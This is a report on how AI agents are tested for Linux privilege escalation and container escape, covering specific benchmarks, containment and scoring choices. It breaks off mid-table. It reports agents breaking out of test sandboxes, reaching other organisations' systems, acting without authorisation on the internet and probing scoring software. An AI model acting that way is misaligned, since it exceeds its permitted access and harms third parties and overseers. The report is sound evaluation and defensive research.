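# Testing AI agents on privilege escalation and container escape

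## What privilege escalation and container escape are, and why AI agents are tested on them

Privilege escalation and container escape are two ways of getting past the limits that a computer's owner has set. In local privilege escalation, someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains rights they weren't given, usually the administrator's. In a container escape, a program running in an isolated part of a machine gains access to the machine itself. Both are long-standing concerns in computer security, and since 2023 researchers have also used them to test AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs commands in a loop, reads the results and decides what to do next. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold.

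In a typical test, the testers set up a machine with a weakness, put the agent on it with limited rights, and hide a secret string, called the flag, where the agent can read it only after a successful breach. They limit the attempt by the number of rounds in the loop or by a token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write. The agent succeeds if it submits the flag within that limit.

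### Root, the kernel and the container

Most tests in this field run on Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, devices and what each program may do. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel checks whether the program's account has permission. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page, processes with the privileges of root, the administrator account, bypass all of these checks, while all other processes go through them in full. An intruder can therefore do some harm with an ordinary account but can read and change almost everything with root.

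Since version 2.2, Linux has split root's powers into separate units that an administrator can grant one by one, so an attacker who takes over a program gets only the powers that program held. Some units are very broad, and the Linux manual's notes for developers call one of them "the new root". A process running as root inside a container can therefore hold only a few of root's real powers or, if the container was set up carelessly, nearly all of them.

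A container is a group of programs that is walled off from the rest of its host machine but shares the host's kernel. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, explains that each application gets its own view of the operating system and can see and affect only itself. A container starts from a package that holds the application's files and libraries. For everything else, the application depends on the host's kernel.

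A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs the simulation, sits between that kernel and the host. Virtual machines take up more space and start more slowly than containers, but they are a stronger barrier. The training company CyberDefenders' *Containerization* entry points out that someone who escapes from a container reaches the host and every other container on it, whereas someone escaping from a virtual machine must first defeat the hypervisor.

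The same kernel keeps ordinary users apart from root and containers apart from the host, so a single flaw in it can undo both barriers. Dirty COW, a flaw in the kernel's memory management that became public in 2016, let ordinary users change files they only had permission to read. SandboxEscapeBench, a set of escape tasks from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), includes flaws of this class because they can also open a way out of a container.

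### Three kinds of weakness, four abilities

Many breaches exploit a misconfiguration, which is a weakness in how someone set up a system, rather than a flaw in the kernel or other code. Suppose root runs a maintenance script every night, and an ordinary user can edit that script. The user can then add commands that root will run, even though every program involved works as intended.

A known vulnerability is a software flaw that someone has already published, usually with a fix. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers on many systems. Runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a container built to exploit that reference could reach the host's files. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, so only systems without the fix are still at risk.

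A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The term is little indication of how hard the flaw is to find or use. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a category for AI coding agents, the organisers paid about $1.3 million for 47 zero-days. One of them, a single fault in how OpenAI's Codex handled input, earned its finder $40,000. Rashidi reports that several other entries against Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code matched flaws the vendor already knew about.

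News about AI and hacking tends to merge four abilities that a test should keep apart:

- noticing a weakness, which means recognising that this particular machine has a problem of a familiar kind;
- triggering a flaw, which means making the faulty code misbehave, for instance by crashing it;
- building an exploit, a program or input that turns the flaw into a concrete breach such as root access;
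- finding a new flaw that nobody has described before.

Getting from the second to the third can be hard, because modern systems have mitigations, which are standard defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. If a machine has good mitigations, a crash may never lead to a breach.

There is decent evidence that an agent can be good at one of these abilities and poor at the other. In a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published vulnerabilities when the researchers told it about the flaw, and 7% when they did not. Agents also find weaknesses that they then fail to exploit. In *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), GPT-3.5-Turbo printed a file with the root password several times, picked out the password, searched for it in the same file, and never tried it on the root account. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*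 (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026), a small trained model recognised a route out through the container software in all eight of its failed runs. It usually became root inside a new container but could not turn that into root on the host.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different abilities. Mozilla reported 423 security fixes to the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and credited AI agents with finding most of the flaws. That count does not show how many of them an agent could have exploited. Some benchmarks now test these abilities separately. BountyBench, for example, scores detecting, exploiting and repairing a flaw as different tasks on the same systems, according to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026).

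### Why agents in particular

An outside attacker must get into a container before trying to break out of it, and much of ordinary security work goes into preventing that first step. An AI agent is already inside, so the remaining question is whether the container can confine it. Marchand and colleagues stress that whoever deploys an agent grants it the right to run code inside its container, because running code is its job.

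The barrier around an AI agent is often a plain container. Much open-source agent software, and much of what developers run on their own machines, relies on standard containers made with Docker, the most familiar container software, because these are fast and widely compatible. The largest cloud providers tend to isolate AI workloads with lightweight virtual machines or an extra kernel-like layer instead.

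An agent might attack its container because the model pursues its task by means that nobody wanted, or because hostile text in a web page or file has overridden its instructions. The first happened in 2024, during a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The model found that the testers had left Docker's control interface exposed on their host machine, and used it to start containers and read protected files. Rashidi distinguishes what a model decides from what the machine lets it do, since even a well-behaved model can cause damage on a badly protected system, and a hijacked one achieves nothing if every boundary holds.

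Privilege-escalation tests usually address a different worry, that a person will use a model to attack a system. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) assumes an attacker who already has a working login, perhaps from a phishing email or a reused password, or because the attacker is an employee. The test measures how much more access a model could help that attacker gain. The version of the model matters a good deal here, because a test of the public version measures its safeguards as well as its skill. These safeguards are refusal training and filters that stop a deployed model from helping with attacks. Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted security researchers a model with fewer safeguards.

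### The first benchmark: "LLMs as Hackers"

In 2023, Happe and Cito had GPT-3.5 attack a single vulnerable virtual machine, and it occasionally gained root access. Their follow-up with Kaplan, *LLMs as Hackers*, turned the experiment into a benchmark. That paper also dates from 2023, but the figures below come from its October 2025 revision.

The benchmark consists of twelve virtual machines, each secure except for one planted weakness. The weaknesses are all misconfigurations of the sort taught in training courses: programs that run with root's rights when they should not, passwords left in readable files or reused, scheduled jobs that an ordinary user can tamper with, and an account with too much power over Docker. The team left out kernel flaws because existing tools covered them and exploiting them tends to make machines unstable. The choice has some basis in practice, since professional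 penetration testers, whom companies hire to find weaknesses in their systems, had told Happe and Cito in interviews that they never look for zero-days when escalating privileges because they lack the time.

The agent got an ordinary account and normally up to 60 rounds. In each round it could run a command or try a password. For comparison, a professional tester with seven years' experience had about five minutes per machine, an internet connection and any tools they liked. In some runs the team added a one-line hint about where to look. The table shows how many of the twelve machines each attacker solved. For the Llama models, 8B and 70B are the sizes in billions of parameters.

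| Attacker | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, remembering past commands and output | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, keeping a running summary instead | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, remembering past commands and output | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B, remembering past commands and output | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B, remembering past commands and output | 0 | 2 |
| Two existing automated tools | 2 and 1 | not tested |

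Happe and colleagues called GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to that of human testers, but their human baseline was one person in a hurry, who solved one machine partly by recognising a password from an earlier one. With only twelve machines, each success changes the score by about eight percentage points, so small differences mean little. A more reliable result is that GPT-4-Turbo solved twice as many machines when it kept a summary of what it had learned. The results don't cover flaws in code, because the benchmark has none.

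Three years on, the benchmark is too easy for the strongest models. When Normann and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the twelve scenarios, it became root in all 120 runs within 20 rounds. They also trained a small model, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, to a 93.3% success rate. They took care to keep the benchmark's passwords, file names and other specifics out of that training. The machines are public, and nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that such details were kept out of Claude's training, so some of its perfect score could come from familiarity. But familiarity is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because these are standard weaknesses that any professional would know. The benchmark remains useful for comparing small models or measuring speed. With only five rounds, Claude's success rate was 66.7% and the small trained model's was 78.3%.

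### Elicitation, or why a low score can mean a weak test

The jump from four machines to eight, with no change to the model, is an example of elicitation, which means choosing test conditions so that a score reflects what the model can do. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the test may have hindered it.

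Sometimes the obstacle is as trivial as a formatting mistake. Llama 3 8B solved nothing without hints, and Happe and colleagues found that it had phrased its request in the required form in only 30% of its 720 rounds. A simple correction for common slips raised the share of usable commands to 62%. The model still failed, so the conclusion that it was weak holds, but a tester could not have known that without examining the rounds. Refusals are another obstacle. Probst and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined some of the work, and they replaced it with a version from which someone had removed the safety training.

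Scores also depend on how many rounds a model gets and how detailed its instructions are. Normann and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 scored 52.5% after 20 rounds and 92.5% after 60. The small model Qwen3 4B fell from 42.1% to 21.7% when they replaced their detailed instructions with minimal ones. In both cases, someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated the model.

Probst and colleagues report the largest effect in this line of work. They raised the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from 8% to 67% on the same twelve tasks by giving hints and improving the scaffold, with changes such as having the model analyse each result before acting and supplying reference material. They counted a task as solved if the model managed it in at least one of three tries, which raises all the figures. The better scaffold alone helped these two models only slightly,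 and most of the gain appeared when they combined it with hints. They concluded that small models were held back by difficulty in finding the weakness rather than in exploiting it.

It is debatable whether a fair test should include hints. With hints, the model has less to notice on its own, so the score describes a model working with a knowledgeable helper. Probst and colleagues argue that attackers routinely get such information from scanning tools. The earlier benchmark gives some reason to doubt that a tool's output is equivalent to human-written hints. GPT-4-Turbo solved eight machines with hints written by people, but only five with pointers drawn automatically from a scanning tool's output. Someone who commissions a test should probably ask for scores with and without hints, and for the transcripts of the failures.

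Even good elicitation does not show the most that a publicly downloadable model could do, because users can train it further. Normann and colleagues estimate that the training that raised their small model's score from 40.8% to 93.3% cost about $121.

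## Choosing the tasks and containing the test

Whoever commissions a test should first write down the claim they want it to support. A company that runs coding agents in Docker containers may want to claim that an agent can't get out of its particular setup. It should test a strong model in a copy of its own container, without planting any weaknesses. An AI developer may want to claim that a new model gives attackers little help in turning a published kernel flaw into root access. Testing that claim requires many real flaws, and the testers can tell the model about each one, because an attacker would have read about it too. A government institute that wants to track progress from model to model needs a fixed set of tasks, from easy to hard, with known solutions.

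### SandboxEscapeBench: containers with a known way out

SandboxEscapeBench compares how well different AI models escape from containers. Marchand and colleagues built it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The agent starts with a command line inside a Linux container, in most tasks as the container's root user, and must reach the host and read a flag there. The instructions do not name the weakness to exploit, but a variant of the test adds a hint that does.

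The 18 tasks follow a published survey that sorts container weaknesses into five layers, and the team used three of those layers. Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that starts and manages containers across many machines. In one of them, the container holds an account that can create new containers, including ones with far too many privileges. Eight tasks involve the runtime, the software and settings that run a single container, and six involve the host's kernel. Ten of the 18 tasks rely on published software flaws and the other eight on misconfigurations. The team left out flaws in the applications inside a container, because these differ between applications, and hardware attacks, because they need special equipment.

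One expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional who knows container escapes would need to complete it. Level 1 means less than ten minutes, and the level 5 tasks would take an estimated one to two hours. Two other experts then rated the tasks independently. The three experts' agreement was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Any two of them gave the same rating to only 9 to 11 of the 18 tasks, but they never differed by more than two levels. The ratings are therefore good enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones, but a difference of one level means little. Three of the level 3 tasks have the same time estimate as the level 5 tasks. The ratings also describe difficulty for people, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, later succeeded more often at level 5 than at level 4.

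A benchmark also needs proof that each task is possible. Marchand and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every task, a script that exploits the planted weakness and retrieves the flag. They then gave the model this script and ran the tests to confirm that the task worked and that the surrounding software registered the success.

The opposite fault is a task that an agent can solve without the skill being tested. During development, models found four unintended routes. Two used default logins that came with the virtual machine software, and two exploited a different, easier flaw in the same outdated kernel. The team closed these routes and checked the transcripts of successful escapes for other unintended routes. Anyone who buys a custom test should ask for a working solution to each task and an account of how the agents succeeded.

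SandboxEscapeBench uses flaws with known exploits rather than zero-days, because a fixed set allows a controlled comparison between models. The tests have no monitoring or intrusion detection, so the agent does not need to stay hidden. A high score shows that a model can escape an unmonitored container that is badly configured or outdated.

### ExploitGym: the flaw supplied, the exploit missing

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It must turn these into an exploit that runs code with rights it should not have. By default the team withholds the fix,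 which would reveal the flaw's exact cause. The co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though the academic members designed the benchmark and its methods.

The kernel tasks are the most relevant to privilege escalation. The agent controls a restricted program inside a virtual machine, and the flag is on a storage device that even root inside a container can't open, so the agent has to exploit the kernel itself. The other 705 tasks, almost four fifths of the benchmark, involve taking over a program, which is closer to an attacker's first break-in. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of kernel exploitation.

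Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, some of the tasks may be impossible. Some of the kernel flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits, so those flaws are certainly exploitable. Others come from syzbot, Google's automated search for kernel crashes, whose reports include a way to trigger the flaw but no exploit. Researchers can still use the benchmark to compare two models under the same conditions, but they can't use it to measure what share of exploitable flaws a model can exploit.

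Testers can switch some mitigations on or off for each task, and the main results come from runs with them off. A developer making a claim about well-maintained systems should ask for the results with mitigations on.

### ExploitBench: credit for partial progress

ExploitGym gives no credit to an agent that completes most of the steps but fails at the last one. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from flaw to breach into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers. An agent first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the flaw, then gains limited control over memory inside V8's protective barrier. In the last two tiers, it extends that control beyond the barrier and then runs code of its choice. The benchmark covers 41 V8 flaws, with the standard mitigations on. The agent gets a description and the fix, but no input that triggers the flaw.

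In the main runs, none of the eight publicly available models managed to run code of its choice, so a pass-or-fail test would have given all of them zero. The finer scale showed that four often gained some control over memory, while the other four mostly got no further than triggering the flaw. A developer who wants early warning of a dangerous ability would learn much more from the finer scale.

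Reaching the lowest tier is little evidence of skill, because the fix points to the faulty code. Some fixes also include a test that triggers the flaw, which makes the next tier easier. Lee and Brumley do not measure whether an exploit would work against an unknown version of the software, or whether an attacker could turn it into a usable attack. ExploitBench also tests V8, which is neither a kernel nor a container. It is therefore useful here mainly as a design to copy. The copy would need new checks, because several of the existing ones depend on how V8 works.

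Lee and Brumley also fixed the version of every outside package, so that someone who rebuilds the test next year gets the same system. They point out that ExploitGym downloads current packages when someone builds it, which could change a task without anyone noticing.

### SandboxBench: testing one's own container

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* is the closest match for the company with its own Docker setup. Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Of SandboxBench's 15 challenges, eight require the agent to escape the container, three to send data out past a network filter, and four to find planted passwords or keys. Seven of the escapes rely on a planted misconfiguration. The eighth uses a default container, so the agent would have to discover a new technique or a flaw in Docker itself. Users can replace the supplied container with their own.

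An escape shows that the container has a weakness, but if the agent fails to escape, the container may have held or the agent may never have made a competent attempt. The published results also show why reference solutions matter. All three models in the detailed results failed an escape for which the container lacked the necessary files, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to find a secret in a cloud service that did not exist in the test. Neither failure is evidence about the models' skill. Before trusting a good result on its own container, a company should plant a weakness in a copy and confirm that the same agent finds it.

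The table shows which of the four abilities each benchmark measures.

| Benchmark | Noticing a weakness | Triggering a flaw | Building an exploit | Finding a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | Yes, unless the tester gives hints | Only as part of an escape | Yes, for known weaknesses | No |
| ExploitGym | No, the agent gets the flaw | No, the agent gets a triggering input | Yes | No, success requires the supplied flaw |
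| ExploitBench | No, the agent gets the fix | Yes | Yes, step by step | No |
| SandboxBench | Yes, in the mode without hints | No | Simple ones, for misconfigurations | In one challenge |

None of the four benchmarks has live defenders who might notice the agent and shut it out, and none gives credit for stealth. They all run on Linux, and Wang and colleagues list Windows, iOS and Android among the systems they do not cover. A company whose staff work on Windows laptops can't infer from these benchmarks how well an agent would escalate privileges on those laptops.

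### When the solutions are already public

A model may have seen the solution to a task during training, a problem known as contamination. SandboxEscapeBench is exposed to this problem because it uses weaknesses for which someone had already published a working exploit. There is some evidence that models use what they remember from training. In one of the unintended escapes, the model recalled that the virtual machine software came with a publicly known login key and where to find it.

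How much memorisation matters depends on the claim. An attacker facing an outdated system would use a memorised exploit, so recall is part of the ability when the claim is about that attacker. But recall would inflate the score if the claim is that a model can work out an attack on an unfamiliar flaw.

Lee and Brumley change secret values and memory positions between rounds, so that an exploit with fixed addresses fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit for them. They think the models were recalling general techniques, as a human expert would, but do not claim to have ruled out memorised exploits. Wang and colleagues argue that contamination is less of a worry in ExploitGym because many of its tasks have no published solution. That argument is weakest for the flaws from kernelCTF, which come with full exploits and written explanations. SandboxBench's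 documentation contains the planted secrets, and an agent passes each of the four discovery challenges if it outputs two of them. A model that had memorised the documentation could pass those challenges without searching.

The best protection is a set of unpublished tasks. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that the institute released only tasks based on known classes of vulnerability and kept a private set for its own tests. But outsiders can't check private tasks, and running them on a commercial model usually means sending them to the developer's servers, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them. If a model does much better on public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, memorization is a likely reason.

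### A container inside a virtual machine

An agent that escapes its container needs to arrive somewhere harmless, so Marchand and colleagues put the container inside a virtual machine. For each attempt, the testing software creates the virtual machine, places the flag among the virtual machine's files and starts the container. An agent that escapes can read the flag, but the hypervisor still separates it from the real computer. The language model runs elsewhere, and software on the outside passes the model's commands into the container and returns the output.

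A separate virtual machine for each attempt also limits the damage from failed exploits. In later, longer runs of SandboxEscapeBench, agents made the virtual machine unresponsive 18 times, typically after attacking the kernel. On a shared machine, such a crash could have ruined other attempts.

Some benchmarks lack this protection. SandboxBench's standard setup uses only containers, and an agent passes an escape challenge by writing a file on the host. The documentation requires users to acknowledge the risks before they start. They would be wise to run it only on a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing else. ExploitGym puts its kernel targets in virtual machines, but each agent works from an ordinary Docker container. When the model under test is good at escaping containers, the testers have to secure that container as carefully as the target.

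The outer layer has to contain an agent even after it succeeds at the task. In a kernel test, the virtual machine must run a flawed kernel, and a successful agent may gain full control of that virtual machine, so the host needs a current, fully patched kernel and hypervisor. In July 2026, agents used a known kernel flaw to escape a container on OpenAI's own systems and gain root on the host, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*. Marchand and colleagues note that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

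The virtual machine should also contain no passwords, access keys or shared folders that give access to other systems. The default logins in SandboxEscapeBench gave access only to the virtual machine, where the agent could do no harm, but similar logins on the real host would have defeated the containment.

The scoring software also needs protection. In ExploitBench, it runs in the same container as the agent, protected by file permissions and a separate user account. Lee and Brumley found 19 instances in which agents tried and failed to inspect the scoring software or gain higher rights. These protections are reasonable in a browser test, but an agent that becomes root can bypass them. In a privilege-escalation test, the scoring software should run on another machine.

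Even a careful setup like this one relies on the agent being unable to break the hypervisor. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test this, because it excludes escapes from the virtual machine. The assumption will be harder to defend if models get better at finding zero-days. Testers of the strongest models should probably use separate physical hardware with no route to anything valuable.

### How much network access to allow

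Real attackers use the internet to look up documentation, download tools and fetch published exploits. An agent without internet access may fail simply because a compiler is missing, but an agent with access can look up the answer or attack someone else's computer.

The benchmarks strike this balance differently. SandboxEscapeBench connects the agent to the virtual machine and the internet but gives it no search tool. ExploitGym blocks all outside addresses except an approved list from which the agent can install ordinary software packages and the tools for building V8. Wang and colleagues did this for security and to stop agents from searching the web for solutions.

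Some critics object to even a narrow connection. After OpenAI's containment failure in 2026, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to a proxy, a server that fetches outside files for them, had been entirely unnecessary. Testers could copy the packages into the environment beforehand. They would have to guess which ones the agent will need, and a wrong guess would lower the score, but that is a much smaller problem than an attack on a stranger's system.

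Full internet access can lead to harm even if the container and the virtual machine both hold, because no sandbox can prevent misuse of a connection that testers have opened on purpose. In August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which researchers had deliberately given it access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI said that it had found no resulting real-world harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox. For a claim about container escape, it is safest to test without internet access, since everything the agent has to attack is on one machine. If the claim requires a network, testers can simulate one.

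### What developers changed after the failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had left a cybersecurity test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (Borah, 2026) reports that OpenAI was running ExploitGym at the time.

Anthropic first halted all cyber evaluations that could reach the internet while it reviewed its infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Reuters reported that the company paused external evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly, and had resumed external testing with new safeguards by 31 August. Anthropic also paused some of its AI training, and OpenAI paused some of its model work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took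 unauthorized actions* (2026).

The most specific list of Anthropic's new safeguards comes from a vendor's blog post, Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, so the details deserve some caution. The four safeguards are instructions that tell the model the boundaries of the test, technical checks that the sandbox is isolated, automated monitoring for attempts to leave, and a way to end a run before an unauthorised action takes place. The instructions are the weakest because they work only if the model follows them. The isolation check is probably the most valuable for anyone who hires an outside tester. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its July incidents on a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, and a check before the first run might have caught it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes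 model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also planned new rules for third-party testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

OpenAI's experience shows why monitoring needs a rule for when to stop a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, weeks before the breach became public, and the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. A contract for a test should name the events that end a run automatically and the person who can end it at any hour. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI set out a plan covering containment, monitoring, the model's behaviour and incident response. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and two AI safety organisations,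 METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic has also changed its choice of tasks, and now gives unreleased models a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that they can't solve within the permitted boundaries. A well-behaved model should stop and report the problem, while a dangerous one may look for a solution outside those boundaries. Most benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but this test is informative because the task is impossible. The company concedes that it had no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its earlier checks, and that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to identify before release. A model that passes this test therefore needs the same containment as one that fails.

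## How test conditions change the score

Testers also have to decide how long the agent may work, what to tell it, which scaffold to run it in, and which version of the model to use. Any of these choices can change the score as much as a different model would. They also determine which claims the score can support. For example, a test of the public version on a small budget is decent evidence of what a casual user could do with the product, but poor evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with a model that doesn't refuse.

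### Token budgets

A token is a word or part of a word. The tokens an agent reads count towards its budget, and it typically rereads its own record in every round, so it can use millions of tokens while writing only a few pages of commands.

On SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. From the records, they worked out how many attempts would have succeeded if they had stopped every run earlier. The success rate S rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget B, so S ≈ a + b × log₂B, where b is the gain from each doubling of the budget. Until the success rate nears 100%, going from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens therefore adds about as much as going from one million to two million.

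AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the same pattern in the institute's private hacking tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or about five percentage points more each time the token budget doubles. An increase that large could make a reassuring result worrying.

The formula describes an average over many weaknesses, and a single weakness can behave differently. In one SandboxEscapeBench task, successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, so a budget slightly too small would have produced a score of zero. In another, successful attempts varied widely in length, so several short attempts might work better than one long one. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model with no successes at 100,000 tokens may still be able to exploit the weakness.

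Small token budgets used to lower scores less, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help them. AISI and the security company Irregular raised their limits and found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

One explanation, from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, is that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes four times out of five. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because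 the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested models on *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures, but a much bigger budget brought almost no improvement. Testers can't tell whether the limit caused the failures by counting the runs that hit it, so they have to try a larger budget.

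*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends comparing token budgets on the same completed runs, as Marchand and colleagues did, because separate batches of runs also differ by chance. A weakness of this method is that an agent might have worked differently if it had known it had fewer tokens.

Success can also level off before models reach the limit of their ability. Marchand and colleagues later gave newer models 100 million tokens, and success on the hard tasks stopped rising. However, the agents often broke their own sandbox while attempting an exploit, which left them unable to continue. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures and in 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The team counted these runs as failures because a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the attack. That is reasonable, but the results don't show whether the models could have gone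 further with the remaining tokens.

The newer models also had 40 times the budget of the original nine, so their final scores reflect the larger budget as well as better models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range. It notes that success at high budgets indicates what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, and success at low budgets what someone with little money could.

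Long runs are fairly inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although a full test needs many tasks and several attempts at each. To choose a limit, Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed, and it rises again when the limit is very high, because attempts that won't succeed keep using tokens. AISI suggests finding the limit between these extremes where the cost per success is lowest. That seems right for estimating what an attack would cost, but a test of the most a model can do should use a higher limit, because some of the hardest tasks are solved only late in a run. A client who can't afford that for every task could have the testers rerun a sample of the failures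 with ten times the limit.

### Time limits and turn limits

ExploitGym limits time instead of tokens. In the main runs, each agent had two hours per task. GPT-5.5 was still working when time ran out on 36% of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. Wang and colleagues then gave two models up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept gaining well past two hours, with no clear levelling off.

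The two-hour limit therefore gave a fair estimate of Opus 4.6's ability but underestimated Mythos Preview's, so the gap between their scores depends on how much time they get. Because of the cost, the team did not repeat the experiment with GPT-5.5, which had run out of time more often than Mythos Preview.

Under a time limit, an agent's score also depends on how fast the developer's servers respond. Lee and Brumley instead chose a limit of 300 turns for ExploitBench, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They criticise ExploitGym because its models differed about eightfold in the number of turns they took under the same time limit. Much of that difference is not due to speed, because Claude Opus 4.7, which made the fewest calls (an average of 54 per task), also stopped after 14 minutes on average. Dividing each model's average calls by its average time gives a better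 idea of speed. GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 calls a minute and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, made about 2.1, which is still a large handicap for the slower model.

Turns aren't a neutral unit either, because the models in ExploitBench differed about threefold in how much they wrote per turn. A limit on spending would penalise models with high prices. Testers have to pick one limit to end the run, but they can record all four quantities so readers can check whether a ranking holds under another measure.

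### What the testers tell the agent

Marchand and colleagues also ran SandboxEscapeBench with hints that named the weakness. On budgets under 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a lot, which suggests that finding the weakness was the main difficulty early on. On larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's.

Both models scored 0.40 on level 3 tasks without hints, so testing only without hints would not have shown the difference between them. Opus 4.5 would be more useful to an attacker who has already read about a flaw.

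It is unclear why GPT-5 gained so little. Marchand and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it learns useful things about the container when it explores freely and that a hint narrows its search too soon. GPT-5 may also have already been finding the weakness in most runs and failing at the exploit, so a hint would have helped little. Testers could check this by reading the failed runs to see whether the agent had identified the weakness.

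Instructions can differ between models within one benchmark. In ExploitGym, every model received the same instructions except Mythos Preview, which also received a file of guidance. Wang and colleagues disclose this, but they don't measure how much the file helped. They also acknowledge that a single set of instructions may suit one model better than another.

The agent also learns from the test environment. ExploitBench lets an agent submit work any number of times and tells it which steps it has completed, so the agent can perfect one step before moving on. ExploitGym lets the agent reset the target after a crash, but in SandboxEscapeBench an agent that crashes its sandbox usually loses the attempt. A real attacker might rehearse on a copy of the target and crash it many times, but might get only one try at the target itself. Testers should decide which situation to imitate before allowing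 resets.

### The scaffold

In ExploitGym, each model ran in the coding tool that its developer recommends. The Claude models and GLM-5.1 used Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models used OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used Google's Gemini CLI. This setup is realistic because many people use the models this way. However, each score measures the model and the tool together, so readers can't tell from the results how much each contributed. The reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts, also varied.

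Lee and Brumley tried to separate the two. They ran every model in the same plain scaffold, first without coaching and then with it. The coaching was an automatic message sent when an agent had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns, or had stopped early. They also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model gained at least limited control over memory in the best of three runs.

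| Scaffold | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
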